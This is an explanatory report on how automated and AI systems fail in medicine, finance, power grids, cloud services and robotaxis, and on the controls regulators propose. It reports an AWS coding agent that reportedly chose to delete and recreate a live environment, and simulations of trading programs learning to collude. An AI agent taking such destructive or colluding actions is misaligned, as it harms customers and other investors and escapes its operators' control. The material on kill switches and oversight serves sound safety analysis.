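Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI had also not helped the experienced doctors, perhaps because some of them disliked it or paid it little attention. Doctors who barely relied on the software would have lost little skill from using it.

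The two studies also measured different situations. Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors who were using AI with some patients and working without it on others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues observed doctors after the AI had been withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even if it is, doctors in a hospital whose software suddenly fails will have been using it until then, so the Polish results from Budzyń and colleagues are more relevant to how well doctors would serve as a fallback.

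AI may have a different effect on doctors who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

A hospital could regularly have doctors work without AI and track how often they find adenomas. By the formula for comparing two rates in a staged release, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after. A department could collect that many, but most individual doctors would take years, so a hospital may know that detection without AI has declined but not which doctors need practice.

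### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for AI models that are retrained often. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

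A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's records if, in a separate set of recent patients, the new version catches at least 60% of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for no more than 5% of patients without sepsis. A plan that covered only adults would not allow the manufacturer to start offering the model for children.

Such a plan controls changes to the model, but many of the problems with sepsis prediction came from the hospitals' patients, definitions and routines. A model that nobody updates can still become unsuitable when a new disease arrives. The acceptance test also has a weakness, because the recent records may already reflect doctors' responses to the previous version's alerts.

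Ren and colleagues describe adverse event reports as a key source for monitoring devices after release, but these reports can't reveal a missed case of sepsis that nobody connects with the software. Recall records are also incomplete. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so if a manufacturer corrects a fault through a planned update, the fault may never appear in the statistics. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

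Lee and colleagues propose that some clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would give manufacturers a reason to collect evidence that is now missing. They would still need hospitals' help, because finding the patients a model missed requires records of everyone who became ill.

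## Finance: market accidents and their investigations

Stock exchanges keep more complete records than hospitals do. They log orders and trades to a fraction of a second, so investigators can see what each firm did and when. Investigators found the fault behind Knight Capital's failure in 2012, but the firm's engineers had needed to know it while the failure was happening that morning. After the Flash Crash of 2010, investigators had records of the trades but still disagreed about the cause. In both accidents, conventional programs acted faster than people could diagnose the problem, and an AI agent that trades or makes payments can do the same.

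### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares already traded to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when it should. The fault had no effect for the next seven years.

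1. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
2. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
3. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
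4. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.
5. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

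Installing the code in stages gave Knight no useful evidence, because the exchange's program had not started and the new code had no real orders to process. The engineers tried to fix the failure by rolling back the new code, which is often a good response when a failure occurs on the day of a change. The SEC doesn't record their reasoning, but the rollback made sense only if the new code was at fault. The fault was in the old code, and the rollback left its trigger, the flag on incoming orders, in place.

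Knight would have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without diagnosing the fault, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. It also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have revealed the excess whatever the cause. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about one second.

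Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

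### The official account of the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and quickly recovered much of the loss. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). That autumn, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

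That account begins with the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. An extract in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a program for selling 75,000 of these contracts for Waddell & Reed, an investment company in Kansas. Its target was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within very short periods, bought the first contracts sold for about nine minutes and then began selling aggressively, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Because there were too few other buyers, they then traded the same contracts rapidly among themselves.

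Their trading raised the volume, which made the original program sell faster. Suppose volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute only because the same contracts keep changing hands. A program that sells 9% of volume then raises its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 contracts a minute, although no new buyers have arrived.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the fall spread to shares through firms that trade on price differences between markets. As the futures fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., these firms bought futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down. The official report identified a separate shortage of buyers and sellers in individual stocks.

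### Why the trading records did not settle the cause

The SEC's staff analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). They still had not identified the exact causes when they first briefed their advisory committee. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* lists the factors they were studying, including a wave of futures sales, delayed market data, poor coordination among exchanges and a sudden withdrawal by market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell.

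*The Flash Crash*, an academic analysis, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. Their usual behaviour may have made the fall worse, but it can't explain why the market crashed that day and not the day before. The analysis points instead to a large, brief imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and investors who wanted to buy. That fits the official account's emphasis on a large seller. But a program that sells 9% of the volume leaves 91% of the sales to other traders, so how much of the fall it caused remains open to argument.

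In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders and planning to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea did not establish that the market would have held up without him.

Trading records show who traded, when and at what price, but not what would have happened if one trader had stayed away. Engineers could rerun Knight's router with the right code on the eighth server, but nobody can rerun a market without Waddell & Reed, because every other trader would have seen different prices and might have acted differently. Records also can't directly show intent, and because honest traders cancel orders too, cancellations alone don't prove spoofing. The explanation affects the remedy, since regulators could limit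 how automatic selling programs work if large sales by those programs caused the crash, while spoofing calls for closer surveillance.

### Trading halts

The E-Mini stopped falling before anyone had explained why it fell. At about 2:45:28 p.m., after the price dropped 12.75 points in roughly half a second, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), argues that the pause gave buyers time to return and led to the recovery.

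CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause. But the timing supports its claim, and so does the finding in *The Flash Crash* that longer-term buyers eventually stepped in. A halt responds to price movements, so it works the same way whether the cause is a large sale, a software fault or spoofing. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton argued for standard "deep breath mechanisms" even though he saw no single cause of the crash.

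Later pauses were more selective. In December 2018, CME paused trading in share-index futures several times, for ten seconds each time. During the pauses it accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to trade immediately at the market price, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). Prices still fell sharply, although CME said they would have fallen further without the pauses.

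A trading pause helps when willing buyers exist and need time to respond. It doesn't repair a faulty program, so Knight Capital's router would have kept sending unwanted orders when trading resumed. A halt in one market can also leave related markets open.

### How AI could make firms act alike

A failure at one bank, such as JPMorgan Chase's outage in November 2026, may affect only that bank and its customers. Financial supervisors also worry about many firms making the same decision at once. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (reported in Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had said in a 2024 report that widespread use of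 AI might make firms' models more similar and markets more correlated (cited in Hansen and Lee, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025).

Suppose 100 funds each decide to sell on 10% of days. If they decide independently, 30 or more of them sell on the same day about once in 40 million days. If 40 of the funds follow the same model, at least 40 sell together on one day in ten. Each fund still sells on 10% of days, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would find no difference. If those sales pushed prices down and the model was more likely to sell when prices fell, the first round of selling could trigger another.

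Using different models would not remove the danger, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Different models may also act on the same false news report or faulty price feed. If several firms rent AI from one supplier, an outage could force all of them to stop trading at once.

AI agents could also lead depositors to act alike. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that agents watching for risk on their users' behalf could start a run on banks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. This danger is hypothetical, but such a run could happen without any agent malfunctioning, since each could be protecting its own user's savings.

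The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear that serious AI-related disruption will come sooner than they had expected, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Some of the sources pointed to cyberattacks and rogue agents, which could disrupt markets even if every firm used a different trading model.

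### Testing language models for herding

Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models follow the crowd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing its 32 financial professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and past trades, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The price starts at 50. Each session lasts eight rounds, and in each round a computer picks one trader's decision to carry out. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own signals.

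| Measure | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions when the price adjusts fully to trades | 46% | 61% |
| Rational decisions when traders can't be sure that anyone has useful information | 51% | 97% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. In one case, two agents would have bought at 15.52 even on a bad signal. One explained that a bad signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it was worth 30 on average. But the price already reflected earlier trades. If the probability before the signal was 15.52%, a bad signal changes the odds to

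(0.1552 / 0.8448) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.079,

which gives a probability of about 7.3%. The asset was therefore worth about 7.3, less than half its price. The models avoided herding partly because they neglected what other people's trades revealed.

Herding, or following the crowd, can be profitable. In the version of the experiment with uncertain information, it was the best choice in just over a third of decisions, but the models never herded. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. A trading firm would want the higher payoff, so it might train its models out of the caution that made the original result reassuring.

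In the same experiment, the models all made very few rational decisions when red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, although the colours had no bearing on the asset's value. Firms using these models could all make the same mistake because of a misleading label.

Hansen and Lee measured imitation, which is different from the similarity that worries the Financial Stability Board. The traders in the study received separate signals, whereas ten agents that read the same news report effectively receive one. If they all follow a misleading report, all ten will be wrong without any of them copying another. The study is evidence that language models need not imitate a crowd, but it doesn't show that a market full of similar models would be stable. Hansen and Lee say they were not trying to model a realistic market.

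### Trading programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also learn to coordinate their trades. Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which programs did this and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating those that earned more.

A hypothetical example shows why this can pay. Two programs correctly value a share at 12 cents above its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent.

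| Shares bought by each program | Rise in price | Profit for each program |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (competition) | 8 cents | $160 |
| 3,000 (restraint) | 6 cents | $180 |

Either program could earn $202.50 by buying 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000. But if the other program responded by buying more in later rounds, both would earn less than if each had kept buying 3,000. Programs that trade in the same market repeatedly may therefore learn to limit their buying without being instructed to. Other investors lose because the price moves only 6 cents towards the shares' true value instead of 8.

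A firm that reviewed only its own program might see nothing wrong, because the program would be maximising profit as intended. Finding the coordination would require records from both firms. The simulations show that this behaviour is possible, but they don't establish that it happens in real markets, where traders enter and leave and conditions change.

### How banks validate models they cannot fully explain

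Banks have long relied on models to estimate losses and decide who gets a loan. The main US guidance on these models was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 of 2011. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

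SR 26-2 applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and some AI, such as a neural network that predicts loan defaults, but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

The SR 26-2 guidance doesn't require a complete explanation of how a model works. Validators can compare it with other models or measure how its inputs affect its output. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The same principles apply to a rented model, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

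Banks also compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 240 do. If defaults were independent, the chance of at least 240 would be about 0.3%. But a recession can make many borrowers default at once, so the excess may not come from an error in the model. To check, the bank could run a simpler model on the same borrowers. If both models predicted too few defaults, the economy would be a likely explanation, but if only the complex model did, that would suggest a fault in it. Neither comparison shows whether the bank wrongly rejected people who would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

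### Generative AI and kill switches

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to it. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described regulators' request for comments on generative and agentic AI as planned.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the US government's new term for AI and doesn't mean that the systems surpass human intelligence. The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises and creates no new requirements for them.

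The OCC suggests basing controls on what an AI system could do if it failed rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the framework recognises that one-time validation may not be enough when a model's outputs vary or its supplier changes it.

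The framework therefore emphasizes controls that work while the system is running. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists circuit breakers, rate limits, restricted permissions and ways to stop an agent. These can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has explained. For example, a payment agent might be allowed to send no more than $10,000 an hour without approval, and a separate program could cut off its access if it tried to exceed that limit. Unlike the limit on Knight's account, this one would stop the transactions.

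People can also act as a control, but the OCC warns against approval that is only a formality. A reviewer needs enough information, expertise and time to reject an action, and the authority to stop the system. At Knight, senior staff could see the positions growing, but their screen didn't show the limits and its reports were delayed.

A kill switch also needs someone ready to take over, because stopping an agent may leave payments unfinished or a trading position exposed to price changes. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends that banks keep records from which they can reconstruct an agent's actions, and have procedures for reversing harmful ones. If many firms used the same model and all stopped it after the same alarm to protect themselves, the market could lose many of its buyers and sellers at once.

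## Power, transport and cloud services: case reports

A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. On 14 August 2003, operators in the Ohio control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy worked for more than an hour without realising that their alarm system had stopped. The blackout that followed affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

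### How the blackout of 2003 began

FirstEnergy's operators relied on an energy management system, software that collects measurements from lines and power stations and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. The table follows the reconstruction in *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
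| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the alarm program then stalled | No more alarms came, which looked like good news |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnected and reconnected | A neighbouring company phoned at 14:32, but an operator dismissed the information |
| 14:41 | The main server for alarms failed, and a backup took over | The computer support staff got an automatic page but did not tell the operators |
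| 14:54 | The backup failed | Again, only the support staff got a page |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touched a tree and disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it | Nobody told the operators, and the alarms remained frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touched trees and disconnected | No alarm, but several phone calls about possible problems |
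| 15:42 | An operator told the support staff that the alarms were not working | The operators now knew |
| About 16:06 | The failures began to cascade | |

The backup server didn't help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. This was a common-cause failure, like the loss of both inertial units on Ariane 5.

When a power line disconnects, its power flows through the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines each carry 300 megawatts and can each carry up to 500. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each. If a second fails, the last would have to carry 900, so protective equipment disconnects it. In Ohio, the three lines that touched trees were within their emergency limits at the time, but each loss increased the load on the others and lowered the voltage.

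The operators had time to act. The Task Force's simulations showed that just before 15:05 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the first line disconnected, some of those failures would have overloaded other lines. Grid rules then required operators to make the system secure again within 30 minutes, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know that it had become insecure.

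A second organisation, the Midwest ISO, coordinated the region's grid and should have warned them. It used a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. At about 12:15 the program gave a bad result, and an analyst switched off the automatic runs while he corrected the data. He forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but wrong information about another line then kept the program from working properly. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

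### Losing the alarms without knowing it

After the alarms failed, the rest of FirstEnergy's system still collected valid measurements. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the measurements screen by screen and asked neighbouring companies what they saw. This would have been slow, especially while both servers were down and some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, but it would probably have revealed the disconnected lines. Because the operators thought the alarms were working, they trusted old information and discounted the phone calls that contradicted it. The paper charts on the wall also looked normal for a while, because their pens kept drawing a straight line at the last value received.

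Operators can't easily tell from silence alone that an alarm system has failed. Suppose a working system raises an alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times. The probability of 30 minutes without one is e^(−3), or about 5%, so operators would have to wait half an hour before the silence became suspicious. If the system also sent a test signal every minute, they would notice a failure within a minute or two. FirstEnergy's system had no such signal and no other warning that the alarms had failed.

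The restart at 15:08 gave false reassurance for a similar reason. Diagnostics showed that the expected programs were running, but nobody checked with the control room that an alarm could reach the operators. A test alarm from one substation would have revealed the problem 34 minutes before an operator reported it.

### Finding the software fault

When the operators reported the alarm failure, the support staff did not recognise it or know how to correct it. They discussed a full system restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would leave them with even less information for an unknown time. That evening FirstEnergy and GE, whose subsidiary had supplied the software, concluded that only a full restart would have restored the alarms. If the operators had known this at 15:42, the restart would have taken just as long, but they could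 have weighed it against working without alarms instead of hoping that a smaller repair would succeed.

The cause took much longer to find, as The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes. Investigators also looked for an attack, because the Blaster worm had begun spreading three days before the blackout. The worm infected Windows, which FirstEnergy's system did not run on, but GE did not immediately rule out an indirect effect. About half a dozen GE workers, with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, read through roughly a million lines of code. They finally reproduced the failure in a laboratory by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

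They found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order. Within a window of milliseconds, two processes could write to the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The Register dates the discovery to about eight weeks after the blackout, while NBC News' *Software bug blamed for blackout alarm failure* reports that FirstEnergy said it and its helpers had identified the fault by late October, ten or eleven weeks after the blackout.

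GE said that its customers had used the software for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. The bound for failure-free testing therefore puts the failure rate at no more than one per million hours, with 95% confidence. But more than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 of them running it continuously would accumulate 876,000 hours a year. The record was therefore consistent with nearly one such failure a year across those utilities.

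Until GE found the fault, those utilities were running software whose alarms could fail without warning, and nobody could tell them which conditions to avoid. GE eventually sent them all a fix. In the meantime, a simple test signal would have protected them, even before anyone knew the cause.

Experts disagreed about whether GE could have prevented the failure. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute told The Register that some faults will always escape testing in code this complex. Peter Neumann of SRI International blamed manufacturers for ignoring decades of research on building robust software. Both may be right, because more careful design may exclude a fault that ordinary testing can't be expected to find.

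### Amazon's outages and its AI tools

GE's engineers eventually agreed that a coding error was the cause, but after two sets of incidents at Amazon, people disagreed about whether AI was responsible at all.

According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes. The Financial Times's unnamed sources said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Decoder reports that the outage affected one of two AWS regions in mainland China.

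Amazon says the cause was user error in configuring the role, the set of permissions under which the change ran. It argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Its post does not mention the deletion attributed to Kiro.

*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times article, reports that, according to employees, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and no second person's approval was required in this case. Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise, but Amazon's post does not explain what happened to that safeguard. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory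 for access to live systems.

Amazon has a good case for calling the permissions the root cause. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, whatever its reasoning. But correcting the permissions does not explain why the agent chose a destructive action, and that matters wherever another agent still has broad access. Suppose an engineer with excessive permissions would wrongly delete a live system in one of every 10,000 changes, and an agent in one of every 1,000. With the same misconfigured role, the agent would cause ten times as many outages over the same number of changes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its post gives no counts that would allow readers to check this.

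The Financial Times reported a second AWS incident involving AI. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if the incident affected another Amazon system, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The argument arose again in March 2026, after an outage on Amazon's shopping site left customers unable to pay, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a series of incidents and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note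 and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. The maintenance assistant that Pan, Hong and Xie describe fails in the same way. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

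The agent's advice, the old wiki page, the engineer's trust in the advice and the weak limits on the change all seem to have contributed. Calling the cause "unrelated to AI" leaves no obvious remedy for the agent's advice. Amazon could correct the wiki page, but it would still need to know how often its agents rely on other old pages. Outside investigators could check OpenAI's explanation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face against the agents' transcripts, but for Amazon's incident the public has only the company's statements and leaked documents.

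### The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the dark signals or in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer while traffic built up around them. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

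Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises demand to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach a person. The staff can handle four times the usual demand, but they are no longer an effective fallback when the power cut makes every car need them at once.

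Stopping is usually safe when one car's software can't resolve a situation, but many stopped cars can block a fire engine. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how common the problem was, because the company did not say how many cars had sent a request for help or stalled.

It is also unclear how much the mobile networks contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warns of the danger when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention the networks. More staff or fewer requests would help if the backlog was the main cause, but a car that has lost its connection needs to be able to clear the intersection without remote help.

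Waymo chose to reduce the cars' requests for human confirmation by giving them information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This also removes some of the human checks it had introduced as a precaution. Records of past requests could show whether this is safe. If staff almost always confirmed the car's plan, the checks added little, but if they often corrected it, removing the checks could mean fewer stalled cars but more collisions.

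### Where AI advises and where it controls

In transport, AI already controls Waymo's cars directly, while the FAA's SMART tool only advises air traffic controllers.

Public evidence from named electricity and water operators is harder to find. A useful official source is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the devices and programs that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and switches.

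The agencies write that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Some devices now come with AI built in, and suppliers are adding models that predict changes in grid frequency. Predictive models typically run close to the equipment, while language models are typically used in business offices, sometimes on data exported from the control network. AI systems also forecast when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators.

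This is good evidence that such products exist and that some work close to physical equipment, but weaker evidence of how widely utilities use them. The agencies' table of examples mixes established and potential uses and names no operators, so it can't show that a particular grid or water company has given AI direct control.

*SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, says that infrastructure operators increasingly deploy general-purpose AI, including language models. Its detailed example, in which an assistant recommends an unsafe switching action on a power grid, is hypothetical. The review also warns of "shadow AI", the unapproved use of tools such as public chatbots for troubleshooting or writing code. A utility may therefore depend on AI in places it doesn't know about, and its engineers may not think to check them after an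 unexplained failure.

### Engineering advice for control systems

CISA and its partners warn that the decisions of AI models in operational technology can be hard to explain, which can lengthen recovery. They suggest trying tools that make these decisions easier to understand, but say it is still unclear whether the tools are good enough for industrial use. Much of their other advice would still work if nobody could explain a failure.

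Operators should be able to switch any process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what level of performance will trigger the switch. This resembles runtime assurance. The agencies also recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses.

They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. An AI system that forecasts pump failures from exported data then can't open a valve, even if its advice is wrong.

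Human approval is not always a dependable limit on an AI system. The agencies themselves warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and Waymo's experience shows that the people who give approval can become a bottleneck. A fixed limit on what the system can do doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds.

Operators should keep timestamped logs of the AI system's inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from people and other machines. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log may not show which of them deleted a system. The emergency plan should cover failure of the AI system, including how to bypass or replace it. FirstEnergy's restart suggests that operators should test the whole recovery process, because a program may be running without doing its job.

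| Measure | Danger that it reduces | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or conventional mode | Losing the service while engineers look for the cause | Staff who are out of practice or too few for a large failure |
| Limited authority | Serious damage before anyone understands the failure | Permissions broader than the operator believes |
| Separate, complete logs | Confusing an accident with an attack, or one change with another | Missing entries, or a model whose recorded actions remain hard to explain |
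| Tested recovery | Returning a system to service while it is still broken | A test that checks the program but not the service |
| Regular test signals | Failing to notice that monitoring has stopped | A signal that bypasses the part that failed |

Operators cannot use these measures to find out which other sites have the same fault. They often depend on the supplier for that, as the utilities with GE's software did. The agencies suggest contracts that require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. They also say customers should control when AI features are switched off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier.

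The agencies advise operators to keep refining their models with new data. This may help a model cope with changing conditions, but each update invalidates some of the earlier evidence about its reliability. An operator could reduce this problem by collecting data continuously but updating the model only at planned intervals and retesting it each time.

The advice is voluntary and can be hard to follow. Thapa and colleagues point out that much security research assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while infrastructure operators have to keep old equipment running, have little time for testing and often can't inspect a supplier's model. A water company can't shut off a city's supply every month to test whether its staff can manage without AI. It could test one station at a time, but that wouldn't show whether the same staff could run all the stations at once.

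### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these practices into legal duties for high-risk systems, though those duties do not apply yet. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure could qualify, but one that only predicts next month's electricity bills would not.

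When they do, suppliers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, document how it works, and design it to record events automatically. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which may include backups or fail-safe plans. Operators will have to assign competent people to supervise the system, and they must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the search after the 2003 blackout, but not for a fault that stays unnoticed for a year.

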